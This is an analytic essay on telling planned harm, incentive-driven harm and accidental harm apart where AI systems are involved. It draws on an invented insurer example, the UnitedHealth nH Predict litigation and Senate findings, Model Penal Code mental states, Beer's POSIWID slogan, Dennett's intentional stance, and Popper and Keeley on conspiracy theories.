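# Plan, Incentives or Accident: How to Explain Harm from AI

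## What separates a plan, shared incentives and an accident

When an AI system harms people, or an organisation harms them while using one, investigators tend to explain the harm in one of three ways. Some see a *plan*, in which one person, or several acting together, chose the harm as an end or a means and brought it about. Others give an *incentive explanation*, in which many people each responded to rewards and pressures, and the harm followed though nobody chose it. Others call it an *accident*, caused by error, ignorance or malfunction and serving no one's aim. The same disagreement arises over companies, governments and AI models, because outsiders attribute goals to all of them based on their behaviour.

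Writers on AI risk have drawn these lines in different places. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that most analysts divided the risks into misuse and accident. They argued for adding a "structural" perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the pressures on people who may be both competent and well-meaning. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew on more than 200 real incidents and returned to two categories, intentional and unintentional harm. The first covers harmful design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The second covers malfunctions, failures of human oversight, and harm from working systems used in the wrong setting. Incentives are not a separate category, though they appear in several of the incidents.

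### One insurer, three stories

An invented case helps distinguish the three explanations. A health insurer uses a model to score claims and refuses any that fall below a threshold. Over a year, the model scores thousands of valid claims too low, so patients go unpaid and the insurer saves money.

Perhaps a few managers saw which valid claims cost the most and set the model's threshold so that those claims would fail. Or perhaps nobody decided on the refusals. The data team may have earned its bonus for lower payouts and the claims desk for closing files quickly, while the vendor wanted its contract renewed. Each adjusted its own part of the system until the whole refused too many claims. Or a contractor may have mislabelled several thousand honest old claims as fraudulent, and the model learned from those labels. The saving is the same in every case, so other evidence is needed to tell which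 explanation is true.

| | What the records hold | How the insurer reacts to complaints | What happens when new people take charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Talk of the refusals as something wanted; tests of how many valid claims each setting would refuse; possibly a suspicious gap | It pays the patients who fight and leaves the threshold alone | Refusals fall, unless the newcomers share the aim |
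| Incentives | Targets, bonus schemes and savings forecasts, but nobody proposing to refuse valid claims | Each team passes the complaint on, since no one's pay depends on it | Refusals continue, because the newcomers inherit the targets |
| Accident | A traceable error, and no forecast of the savings it produced | Surprise, a search for the cause, repayment | Refusals continue until someone corrects the labels, then stop, even under the old managers |

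A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth gives some idea of how well these predictions hold in a real case. Patients' families allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to cut off care in nursing facilities, in breach of its contracts. The company denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2026), ordered the company to hand over documents, but did not settle who is right. The documents include the program's development goals, the pay and evaluations of the staff who recommend care, the files of the company's internal AI review board, and the savings the company projected when it bought naviHealth, the program's maker. The order covers documents from as early as January 2017, more than two years before the company says it began using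 the program, because a change in the company's practice would itself be evidence.

Most of what the table calls for is on that list. But the court was deciding what was relevant to a breach of contract, which doesn't require that anyone intended harm. It also let UnitedHealth withhold the program's data, rules and source code, which are the records where a labelling error would appear.

Even when records show that people responded to incentives, whoever set those incentives may have been carrying out a plan that those people knew nothing about. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) cites press reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Incentives would explain the staff's behavior, but whoever set the target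 may have wanted shorter stays or consistent decisions, or may simply have trusted the projections.

An organisation's reaction to complaints is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because organisations can ignore complaints for years even when the harm is accidental. Hoffmann recounts how Arkansas brought in an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained throughout, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

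The complaint against UnitedHealth, as Potter summarises it, alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time but that only about 0.2% ever appealed. If so, the company could correct every appealed error and still keep nearly all the savings from its denials. (The 90% is not an error rate for all denials, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.) *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes emails from a UnitedHealth working group that in December 2022 discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients were likely to appeal. The group described its goal as making the correct decision early. The Senate staff suspected that the company wanted correct decisions mainly where an appeal was likely. The emails fit both explanations. A record of what the company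 did about doubtful denials that nobody was likely to contest would help decide between them.

Replacing the people in charge is, in principle, a cleaner test. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay much the same if one agent behaved differently. They compare the search for a culprit to asking what set off an avalanche instead of what made the slope so steep. In the insurer's case, a sharp fall in refusals after the managers leave points to a plan. If refusals continue, the cause could be bad incentives or bad labels, and telling those apart requires correcting the labels, leaving the bonuses in place, and seeing whether the excess refusals return. Real organisations seldom change one thing at a time. New managers bring new targets, and owners who liked the old results may hire people who will keep producing them.

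### Ends, means and side effects

The definition of a plan covers harm chosen "as an end or as a means", and the second half matters more because few insurers want patients to suffer as an end in itself. An end is what the actor wants, a means is a result the actor needs in order to get it, and a side effect is a result the actor doesn't need. We can tell a means from a side effect by asking whether the project would still succeed without the harm. If the managers tuned the model to save money on valid claims, the scheme would have failed had every valid claim been paid, so the refusals were a means. If they instead bought the model to save on reviewers' wages and it also happened to refuse valid claims, they would have saved the wages even without the refusals. The refusals were then a side effect, even if the managers saw them coming.

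An insurer's accounts can sometimes show whether it was relying on lower administrative costs or on denying claims. CVS, another large American insurer, separated the two kinds of saving in its internal analyses. According to the subcommittee's staff, a CVS presentation from October 2022 estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of hospital and facility admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, while 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. Savings that large make it hard to regard denials as a by-product of office efficiency. They do not show that the denials were wrong, because an insurer may legitimately refuse treatment that a patient does not need, and CVS could say that the $2.5 billion came from such refusals. A plan to save money through denials would be harmful if it relied on refusing *valid* claims, and establishing that takes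 evidence about the claims as well as the savings.

American constitutional law draws the same distinction. Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute lifetime preference for civil service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so the law shut women out of many good posts, as every legislator must have known. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that foreseeing this harm was not enough to show a discriminatory purpose. The legislature must have chosen its course at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", the harm to women. The Court accepted that an inevitable harm supports a strong inference that someone wanted it, but called such an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". It found that the law's history showed no intent to harm women.

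### Four states of mind

There are several states of mind between that of a manager who wants valid claims refused and that of a manager who had no idea, and criminal lawyers have classified them. The usual classification in the United States comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*. The code has no legal force of its own. Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains that it is a template, and that many state legislatures have adopted some or all of it. The code grades a person's state of mind towards a harmful result on four levels.

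A person acts *purposely* if causing the result is their "conscious object". The manager who sets the threshold so that valid claims will fail acts purposely.

A person acts *knowingly* if they are aware that the result is "practically certain", whether or not they want it. For example, a manager acts knowingly if they buy the model to save wages, read a test report showing that it will refuse one valid claim in twenty, and launch it anyway.

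*Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A manager who hears that nobody has checked the labels, understands that this could harm patients, and still launches on schedule may well be reckless.

*Negligence* requires no awareness. The manager is negligent if they never thought about the labels and their failure to notice the problem was a gross departure from reasonable care. If careful checks would also have missed the mislabelling, the manager was not even negligent.

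LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, illustrates the top two steps with a bomb on an aircraft. Wilma plants it to kill two of the hundred people on board, and all hundred die. She killed two people purposely and ninety-eight knowingly. The ninety-eight deaths were a side effect, but few people would think much better of Wilma for that. The law broadly agrees. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), the plurality ranks purpose and knowledge together as the most culpable mental states. According to the ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, Justice Elena Kagan's reason is that both involve a deliberate choice made in full awareness of the harm, whereas recklessness and negligence involve too little concern about a risk.

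The code also covers people who deliberately avoid finding out. When an offence requires knowledge of a fact, awareness of a "high probability" that the fact exists is enough, unless the person actually believes it does not. A manager who suspects that the labels are bad therefore gains little by leaving the audit unread. Federal law is less orderly than the code. In *Mens Rea*, the Congressional Research Service counts dozens of mental-state terms in it, many of them undefined, though most fall loosely into the code's categories.

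Plans are at the top of this scale and accidents are at or near the bottom. Incentive explanations have no fixed place on it, because it grades one person's attitude to one result and they involve many people. At the insurer, the head of data might be reckless, the claims desk negligent and the vendor blameless, with nobody acting purposely. Such cases frustrate prosecutors and the public partly because the harm is large while each person's share of the fault may be small.

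### When an accident is kept

The explanation can also change during a single case, even if the software does not. Suppose the insurer's trouble begins with the mislabelled claims, and an analyst discovers and reports the error in March. By then the annual forecast includes the savings, and in April a committee votes to leave the model as it is. After that vote, the continuing harm is no longer an accident.

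How much worse it has become depends on why the committee voted to keep the model. If repairs would have halted all claims for a month, the members may have kept it in spite of the refusals. If they kept it for the savings, they kept it because of the refusals, and the harm is now a means to those savings. The wording in *Feeney* covers a decision to keep a model, since it applies to a course of action that the decision-maker "selected or reaffirmed". It also allows for mixed motives, because the harm need only be part of the reason. Justice Thurgood Marshall stressed in his dissent that lawmakers often act for several reasons at once and that courts can rarely identify the dominant one.

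The Senate investigation found a real decision roughly similar to this one. In early 2021 UnitedHealth tested a model that sorted requests for treatment into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Minutes of an internal committee record faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. According to the minutes, denials rose because the original reviewers had missed contraindicating evidence. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month, knowing that denials had gone up. The minutes do not establish that the extra denials were wrong, or that the committee approved the model because of them. If the explanation in the minutes is correct, the extra denials were not errors. An outsider would want to know whether anyone checked that explanation against a sample of cases.

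The same result can also come about more slowly, without a vote. CVS tested a model that its staff had built to "Maximize Approvals", and found that the model threatened profits by approving too many admissions the company thought it should deny. The company's documents called these "Mistake" approvals. Any insurer has good reason to look for mistaken approvals, but much less reason to look for mistaken refusals, which cost it nothing unless somebody appeals. A firm that corrects its expensive errors and overlooks its profitable ones will, after a few years, have a system full of profitable errors. Each began as an accident and remained because the firm had little incentive to find it. An outsider would find it very hard to distinguish the result from a plan.

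### What turns on the answer

Each explanation has its own remedy, so choosing the wrong explanation leaves the cause of the harm in place. A plan calls for punishing or removing the planners, an incentive problem calls for different rewards or rules that bind everyone at once, and an accident calls for finding and repairing the fault. If the insurer dismisses its managers when the labels are to blame, the model will keep refusing valid claims under their successors. If it corrects the labels but leaves the bonuses as they were, the teams still have strong reason to return to their old practices. If a regulator redesigns the bonuses when there was a plan, the planners keep their jobs and look for another way to carry it out.

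Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a real case, the Uber test car that killed a person in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off, so a better vision system would not have helped. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. This case is also mixed, because the pressure was structural but particular people made a dangerous choice under it.

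Investigators often have to choose a remedy without the records that would show which explanation is right. Hoffmann notes that intent is a spectrum and that judging borderline cases would take knowledge of internal decisions that outsiders generally lack. The study therefore treats these cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is a reasonable rule for sorting incidents, but the resulting tally cannot show how rare plans are, because the rule counts doubtful cases as unintentional by default.

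There are four broad views on how to explain harm from AI. The first is that a system's results show its purpose, so a system that keeps refusing valid claims has refusal as its goal, whatever its managers say. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, is a similar idea in philosophy. The second is that people often plan serious harm and have good reason to leave few traces. The third is that ordinary incentives produce most such harm, with no need for a plan. The fourth is that most of it comes from error and from organisations gradually slipping into unsafe habits. Supporters of these views disagree about how likely a plan is before seeing any evidence, whether behaviour alone can reveal a goal, when matching conduct shows coordination, whether knowing about a harm amounts to intending it, and how to judge the motives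 of an AI model.

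## The view that purpose shows in results

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, liked to tell audiences that the purpose of a system is what it does, which people often shorten to POSIWID. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves through feedback, and he used the phrase in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). He also saw no point in claiming that a system exists to do something it constantly fails to do.

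Clients often tell consultants what their systems are for. When a system disappoints, its managers can defend it by restating that purpose, and the slogan rules out this defence. Beer said at the University of Valladolid in 2001 that what a system does is "bald fact", and a better starting point than anyone's good intentions.

One of Beer's examples was a car company that kept few spare parts and moved them between repair shops as customers needed them. The parts travelled so slowly that his car broke down in new ways before the first repair was finished. The company may have seen this as a way to tie up less money in stock, but Beer, as a customer, saw a system for not supplying spare parts. He knew this was a little absurd, but it illustrated his point that observers assign purposes to systems. Quality Digest quotes him as writing that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system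 from its actions". His description of the car company could hold even if nobody there wanted to leave customers stranded.

Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist, taught a similar rule. In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows (2009) described a frog that turns right, then left, then round, and catches a fly each time. The frog's purpose therefore has to do with flies. Likewise, a government that proclaims its interest in the environment but gives it little money or effort does not have the purpose of protecting it. Meadows added that a system's purpose need not be one that anyone in it intends. Her example was drug addiction. Desperate people want relief, dealers and bankers want money, governments ban the drugs, and people who are not addicted care more about protecting themselves than about helping addicts recover. Together they keep addiction going, though none of them wants it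 to be widespread.

There is a good case for treating the insurer from the previous section this way. Outsiders cannot read its managers' minds, but they can count refusals. The insurer can print a promise to pay every valid claim without spending the money to keep it, so a patient choosing a policy would do better to study last year's refusals than the brochure. The managers may also all leave within a few years while the refusals continue, so a description of the pattern can stay accurate for longer than a description of the people.

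In 2025, a blogger writing as nelhage distinguished two conclusions that people draw from this advice. The first is that anybody who wants to understand a system should study how it actually behaves, which nelhage considers almost a truism. The second is that persistent harm is evidence of hidden intent, which nelhage considers a useful but fallible rule of thumb. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further than either and recommends starting from the assumption that the machine is never broken and that its results are "precisely what it was designed to do". An investigator who kept that assumption at the insurer would never look for mislabelled claims.

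### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the idea a more careful basis in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. In principle, one could use the laws of physics to trace the electrical signals through its circuits. Dennett called this the *physical stance*, and for a chess computer it would take a hopeless amount of work. One could also read the program and assume that the machine runs as designed, which he called the *design stance*. But by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

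The player can still take the *intentional stance*, which means crediting the computer with goals, such as checkmate, and with information about the board, then working out what a rational player would do with both. Dennett thought the choice of stance was a practical matter. Anyone may refuse to treat the computer as an opponent with goals, "and accept its checkmates".

Predictions from the design stance fail when something breaks. Predictions from the intentional stance also fail when the machine works as designed but the design is poor. Only the physical stance lets anyone predict a malfunction. The intentional stance is therefore least reliable for explaining accidents, and an investigator who applies it to the insurer from the start is likely to mistake a fault for an aim.

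Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned the method of prediction into an account of what it is to have beliefs and desires at all. Any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is, he argued, a believer in the fullest sense. He applied the method to people, fish and chess computers, and even to thermostats. It places no condition on what the system is made of, so it can apply to a company as well. Suppose a state bars insurers from refusing claims over missing referral letters. Someone who treats the insurer as wanting low payouts, and as knowing about the new rule, will predict that it starts refusing on other grounds. If such predictions keep coming true, and nobody could have made them by tracing the movements of each employee, then Dennett's criterion permits talk of the insurer's goals. (Whether a company can be a *group agent*, with views and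 aims distinct from its members', is a further question.)

The philosopher Christian List applies the criterion to AI in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He argues that a description of the low-level algorithms alone would miss much of what many AI systems can do, and that this is a good reason to credit them with beliefs and goals. He acknowledges the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which would count against its having stable beliefs. List treats successful prediction only as evidence that a system has goals, whereas Dennett holds that having goals consists in being predictable in this way. I think List's version is better suited to investigating harm because other evidence can outweigh successful prediction. For example, an engineer who finds the mislabelled claims can conclude that the insurer's model was not aiming to refuse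 valid ones, even if assuming that aim had predicted its scores well.

### When a pattern is real

If a thermostat has goals, it is unclear what lacks them. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone already knew that, so attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern does not help to predict anything. Saying that an insurer refuses claims because it wants to is no better, unless the supposed desire helps to predict something new.

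Dennett answered the opposite worry, that talk of goals is only a convenience for observers who don't know enough physics. He imagined Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker telephoning an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they might still miss that he could have placed the order in countless other ways, or that another person could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. That fact is as objective as the finger movements. Dennett wrote that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance but not how well it works.

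*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) made the difference between a real pattern and a mere way of speaking more exact. Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if each dot is sent separately. If the picture shows five black bars with some stray dots, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. A pattern is real if some description of this kind is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found it yet. As the stray dots multiply, the list of exceptions grows until the message is no shorter than the dot-by-dot list, and the pattern is no longer real. An investigator with 10,000 of the insurer's decisions could apply the same test to the rule "refuse expensive claims from patients who seldom appeal". The rule picks out a real pattern if stating it with all its exceptions takes less information than listing the decisions one by one.

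On this account, several patterns can be real at once, which matters for explaining harm. Dennett imagined two people betting on the same data, one using a simple rule that often fails and the other a complicated rule that rarely does. Both can get rich, and he saw no need to call either of them wrong. Similarly, "it holds down costs" and "it avoids appeals" might both predict the insurer's behaviour well. How far behaviour can narrow down the possible purposes is a separate problem.

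Dennett also argued that a real pattern need not have an orderly cause. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also exists, more cleanly, in the structure of their brains. Dennett replied that order can come from many small events, "as if by a hidden hand". In a company, the counterpart of Fodor's hidden structure would be a memo setting out the policy. On Dennett's account, the insurer could have a goal although nobody wrote such a memo or thought of the policy.

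### The hospital, the buses and the spies

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked Beer's slogan in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does* by applying it to ordinary institutions, with absurd results. The purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian army would be to fight Russia to a years-long stalemate, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital is trying to cure everyone and falls short because cancer is hard to cure, and the army is trying to win but faces an enemy trying to do the same.

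Some readers defended the negative half of Beer's claim, that a system's purpose cannot be something it constantly fails to do. In a follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander answered with the example of Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to stop Israel infiltrating and attacking the country's nuclear programme. People who assume that the service is trying to stop the Israelis can predict that it will question security staff and intercept messages. Without that assumption, they would have no reason to expect espionage rather than some unrelated activity. Alexander made the same argument about the hospital. If its cure rate were about to rise to 70%, its managers would dismiss any proposal to bring the rate back down to two-thirds.

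This is an example of Dennett's intentional stance, and it counts against Beer's view that purpose shows in results. Dennett's method predicts a system's behaviour from what it is trying to do, and a system can try for years and fail. His argument therefore gives good reason to think organisations have goals, but not to infer those goals directly from their results.

Meadows quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who thought the term "side effect" was a misconception, since a side effect is as much an effect as the "principal" one. He was right about causes, because the buses' emissions warm the atmosphere whatever the transport department intended. In reply, Alexander imagined a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide, where a few people happen to ride motorcycles along the pipes. Like the bus system, this department produces both transport and fumes, but no one would expect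 the two to react the same way to an offer of clean engines. Hardin's point is a good reason to count every effect when measuring harm, but it doesn't help predict what a system will do next.

Alexander also complained that people who use the slogan pick whichever effect they like least. He found one critic arguing that the criminal justice system imprisons too many people and so must exist to oppress them, and another arguing that it lets criminals off lightly and so must exist to get people hurt. The choice of system is just as arbitrary. A housing bureau may make homes slightly cheaper while zoning rules and homeowners make them much more expensive, so "the purpose of the system" depends on which of these the critic includes. At the insurer, "the system" might mean the model, the claims department, the company or American health insurance as a whole, and the purpose could differ for each.

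### What the slogan's defenders answer

Most of Alexander's critics said that he had missed the cases Beer meant. The most common reply was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose, and people know about the harm but nobody changes the system, perhaps it is succeeding at something else. Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, added the condition that the outcome must come from the institution's structure, so that a different structure could produce a different outcome. The stalemate in Ukraine doesn't meet this condition, because there is not much Ukraine's army could change to break it. A civil service that rewards caution could reward speed instead. As long as it doesn't, Reddy finds it absurd to say that its purpose is rapid innovation.

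The condition handles the hospital and the army, but it doesn't separate what people want from what they put up with, as an anecdote from one of Alexander's readers shows. Coyotes keep killing a man's outdoor cats, and each time he gets another from the shelter. His neighbour tells him that he is feeding shelter cats to coyotes. The neighbour is right about what is happening, and by the third cat the man must know it too. But he wants a cat, and would be delighted if the coyotes left.

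Leah Libresco Sargeant, another reader, proposed a test that does separate the two, which is to ask whether the system would happily switch if it could have the good result without the bad one. Alexander liked the test but thought it was hard to apply to organisations. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive. The board, the staff and the donors would agree to the switch but the chief executive would not, so it is unclear whether "the charity" would switch.

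In another reply, *The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards*, robotelvis (2025) proposed judging a system by the behaviour it rewards rather than by its results. By this test, fumes are not part of the bus company's purpose, because nobody there earns a bonus for producing them. Bonus rules also have the advantage of usually being written down. A commenter objected that reward schemes can be faulty, and that a reward in one part of an organisation may serve a larger aim. A political party that honours its best fundraisers, for example, still wants power in order to change things. robotelvis accepted this so long as the party also rewards people for serving the larger aim.

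The reward test can give surprising answers. The reported naviHealth target for patients' stays, for example, rewarded agreement with the algorithm. It also rewarded refusing care only if the algorithm's projections were too short, and the target alone doesn't show whether they were.

The last reply was that Beer never meant human intentions. On this reading, he treated a system as a black box and described only what went in and what came out. Reddy took a similar position, saying that people have goals and systems have purposes, as a bird's wings have the purpose of flight although nobody designed them. Alexander answered that "purpose" and "goal" mean the same thing in ordinary speech. He accepted black-box analysis as a method for specialists but thought it a poor way to understand politics. When the Biden administration barred Nvidia from selling advanced chips to China, someone who looked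 only at the results could not have ruled out that it wanted to spare Chinese buyers an inferior product. People ruled that out easily because they knew what officials had said and who had lobbied them.

This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "purpose". If Beer's use of the word implies nothing about what anyone intended, Alexander's examples don't refute the slogan, but the slogan also doesn't support the accusation that the insurer's managers planned the refusals.

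### Blocking the route

A stricter rule keeps much of what is useful in the slogan. Under this rule, an effect counts as a goal only if the system works around obstacles to keep producing it. Meadows's frog passes this test because it catches flies whichever way it has to turn. So do the patterns of human conduct that Dennett described as absorbing disturbances "with great vigor". One of Alexander's readers defended Meadows on these grounds, saying that such a system adapts when people push against it and continues towards the same end. Alexander agreed that this made sense, at least for systems that nobody designed and that contain no people.

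The obstacle test handles his examples well. If the city closes a street, its buses take another, but if it replaces diesel engines with electric ones, no one in the bus system tries to bring back the fumes. The Iranian service is a harder case, because it keeps trying new methods and never achieves the result. To cover it, an observer has to look for effort as well as effects, and drop the negative half of Beer's claim.

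A thermostat also passes the obstacle test, since it runs the boiler for longer when someone opens a window. Dennett accepted this and treated the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that we are justified in talking of goals only when many different kinds of behaviour serve one end and no single mechanism explains them all. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signals, whereas one mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. Bennett's condition makes the obstacle test much harder to pass by luck, because the system has to get round obstacles of different kinds.

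Suppose the insurer's model refuses 10% of valid claims, and a regulator orders the company to lower the threshold. Refusals of valid claims fall to 3%. Over the next year the claims desk asks for more documents, patients miss the deadlines, and the figure climbs back to 9%. The regulator bans refusals for late paperwork. Medical reviewers then begin to doubt that treatments were necessary, and the figure hardly changes. Scores, paperwork and medical reviews work by different mechanisms, but all of them leave valid claims unpaid. An observer could have predicted the broad course of events by assuming that the insurer wanted low payouts, but not by studying only the software.

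If mislabelled claims were the only cause, refusals would probably fall after the regulator lowered the threshold and stay down. But a single obstacle can mislead. If an insurer retrains its model every few months on its own past decisions, old refusals may teach the model to score similar claims even lower. Refusals would then creep back without anyone wanting them to. A different obstacle, cleaning the training data, would expose this loop, because the refusals would stop and requests for paperwork would not replace them.

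The test can also pick out the wrong goal. The insurer may be refusing only as a means of protecting its budget, in which case letting it raise premiums by the amount the refusals save should remove the pressure to refuse. Refusing for that reason is still serious, but it points to a different remedy.

An insurer could pass every version of this test without a planner. In the story where each team follows its own bonus, the claims desk still earns more for closing files quickly after the threshold changes, and a clerk discovers that asking for one more document often closes a file for good. Colleagues copy the clerk. A medical reviewer whose department has gone over budget starts to read patients' notes more strictly. None of them has proposed refusing valid claims, and perhaps none knows that the company's total is back at 9%. Meadows's drug trade is similar, because however many dealers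 the police arrest, others will take their places for the money.

A real plan, on the other hand, can fail the test, because managers who fear the regulator may let refusals fall while it is watching. To identify a planner, investigators would need to know whether anyone at the company tracked the refusals as the grounds for them changed from scores to paperwork, and chose the new method because it would restore the refusals.

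## The view that harm often has planners

Secret plans are common and mostly mundane. Officials hide surveillance programmes, army officers plot coups, and firms mislead their regulators. A company is a convenient place to plan something harmful because its managers already meet in private, its staff have signed confidentiality agreements, and a few people at the top can instruct thousands without telling them why. Planners who know they are doing wrong avoid writing it down, so the lack of a memo is weaker evidence against a plan than it seems. People who hold this view would therefore treat the insurer's managers as suspects from the start, even though bonuses or bad labels could also explain the refusals.

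### Hidden hands

The philosopher Robert Nozick called this a *hidden-hand* explanation, one that traces seemingly accidental or unrelated events to someone's design. Its opposite is an *invisible-hand* explanation, in which a pattern that looks designed arises among people who didn't have it in mind. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, Nozick (1994) observed that hidden-hand explanations tend towards theories of a ruling class or, at the extreme, of a conspiracy.

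Planned and unplanned causes can also combine. Nozick sketched how a ruling class might arise without a planner. Rich parents send their children to the same schools and holiday places, the children marry one another and hire people like themselves, and directors of one company join the boards of others. They discuss public matters that affect them all and start organisations to deal with officials. Once the class exists, its members may deliberately work to preserve it.

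Nozick also considered institutions whose designers arrange the rewards so that people who follow them will produce a chosen pattern without seeing it. Explaining what the staff did by their incentives can leave a planner undetected, as with naviHealth's reported target for patients' stays. At the insurer, an investigator would have to ask whether the same person wrote the bonus schemes and the vendor's contract, and whether that person ever estimated their combined effect.

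### What Popper attacked

The best-known argument against looking for planners comes from Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper attacked what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and "who have planned and conspired to bring it about". He compared it to Homer's picture of the Trojan War, with powerful men in place of the gods. Popper accepted that conspiracies happen, but thought that few succeed, because actions have consequences that nobody foresaw. For example, someone who urgently wants to buy a house pushes up house prices by entering the market, even though they don't want prices to rise. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* notes, Popper thought social science should explain such unforeseen results.

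In *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* (1995), Charles Pigden replied that Popper had refuted a theory nobody holds. Even paranoid politicians lay counterplots, which would be pointless if they thought plots always worked. Pigden defended the more modest claim that conspiracies often help cause events. A coup requires a conspiracy, and enough coups succeed to matter. In 1688 English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to invade, and officers of King James II arranged in advance to desert him. The political order that followed lasted for centuries. Failed plots have large effects too. Communist hardliners failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, and the Soviet Union fell apart soon afterwards.

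Pigden added that people who prefer to blame blunders are still assuming a plan, since nobody can botch something without trying to do it. This is true, but it proves less than he suggests, because a botched attempt at something harmless is still an accident. The contractor who mislabelled the insurer's old claims, for example, was trying to label them correctly.

Pigden's best example is the allowance Parliament gave George II when he became king in 1727, which was far larger than any previous king's. George had delayed announcing who would be prime minister, so the rival factions bid for his favour with public money. Pigden offers three explanations for the delay. Someone close to the king, probably Queen Caroline, may have planned it to get the money. The king may have been genuinely undecided until someone noticed that waiting was profitable and advised him to continue. Or he may just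 have been slow and lucky. Pigden argues that nothing in Popper's reasoning makes the first explanation less likely than the others, and that a historian would have to look for evidence such as notes between the king and queen. The second explanation resembles the case of the insurer's committee that discovered a profitable fault and voted to keep it.

Popper's example of the house buyer is still a useful warning to anyone who has found a plan, because the planners may have wanted something else and may not have foreseen the harm.

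### When too many people would have to lie

If plans are sometimes real and planners hide them, investigators need a way to know when to stop suspecting one. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) looked for a definition that would pick out the theories not worth believing, and found none. The true accounts of Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and funded Nicaraguan rebels, meet every condition he could list.

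Conspiracy theories get much of their appeal from explaining what Keeley calls *errant data*, facts that the accepted account leaves out or seems to contradict. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, drove away in a car with no licence plates. Some people thought a real bomber would not be so stupid and concluded that federal agents had framed him. Their theory explains everything the official account does and the odd details too, so it can look like the better explanation. Keeley answered that even the best theory should not fit all the data, because some of the data are false.

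Keeley thought it unfair of critics to complain, as they often do, that no evidence could ever refute a conspiracy theory. Physicists can assume that neutrinos aren't hiding on purpose, but Richard Nixon was deliberately hiding things from his investigators. An investigator who had dropped the theory at the first contrary evidence might never have uncovered Watergate. Keeley argued that a conspiracy theory should lose credibility as it requires us to distrust more people. The Oklahoma theory at first accused only a few agents of one federal bureau. When the FBI investigated and reported no such plot, believers had to add the FBI to the conspiracy, and then the journalists who had also found nothing. Believers who continue this way end up with few sources they can trust to support any belief.

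If three managers at the insurer set the threshold to fail valid claims, all three must have kept quiet. If the regulator then rescores the claims, traces the refusals to the mislabelled data and finds that correcting the labels stops them, anyone who still believes in the plan must explain away those findings too. But the count of people who must have kept quiet should include only those who would have seen the evidence. An honest auditor who received only the final scores could miss the plan.

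Keeley also thought that large organisations rarely keep big secrets, because somebody will talk out of guilt or self-interest. The record since then is mixed. His 1999 list of popular conspiracy theories included the claim that the U.S. National Security Agency monitored all transatlantic communications. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the agency was running a mass surveillance programme, though not exactly the one Keeley had listed. The leak fits Keeley's prediction that somebody will talk, but how long secrets usually last before that happens has to be estimated separately.

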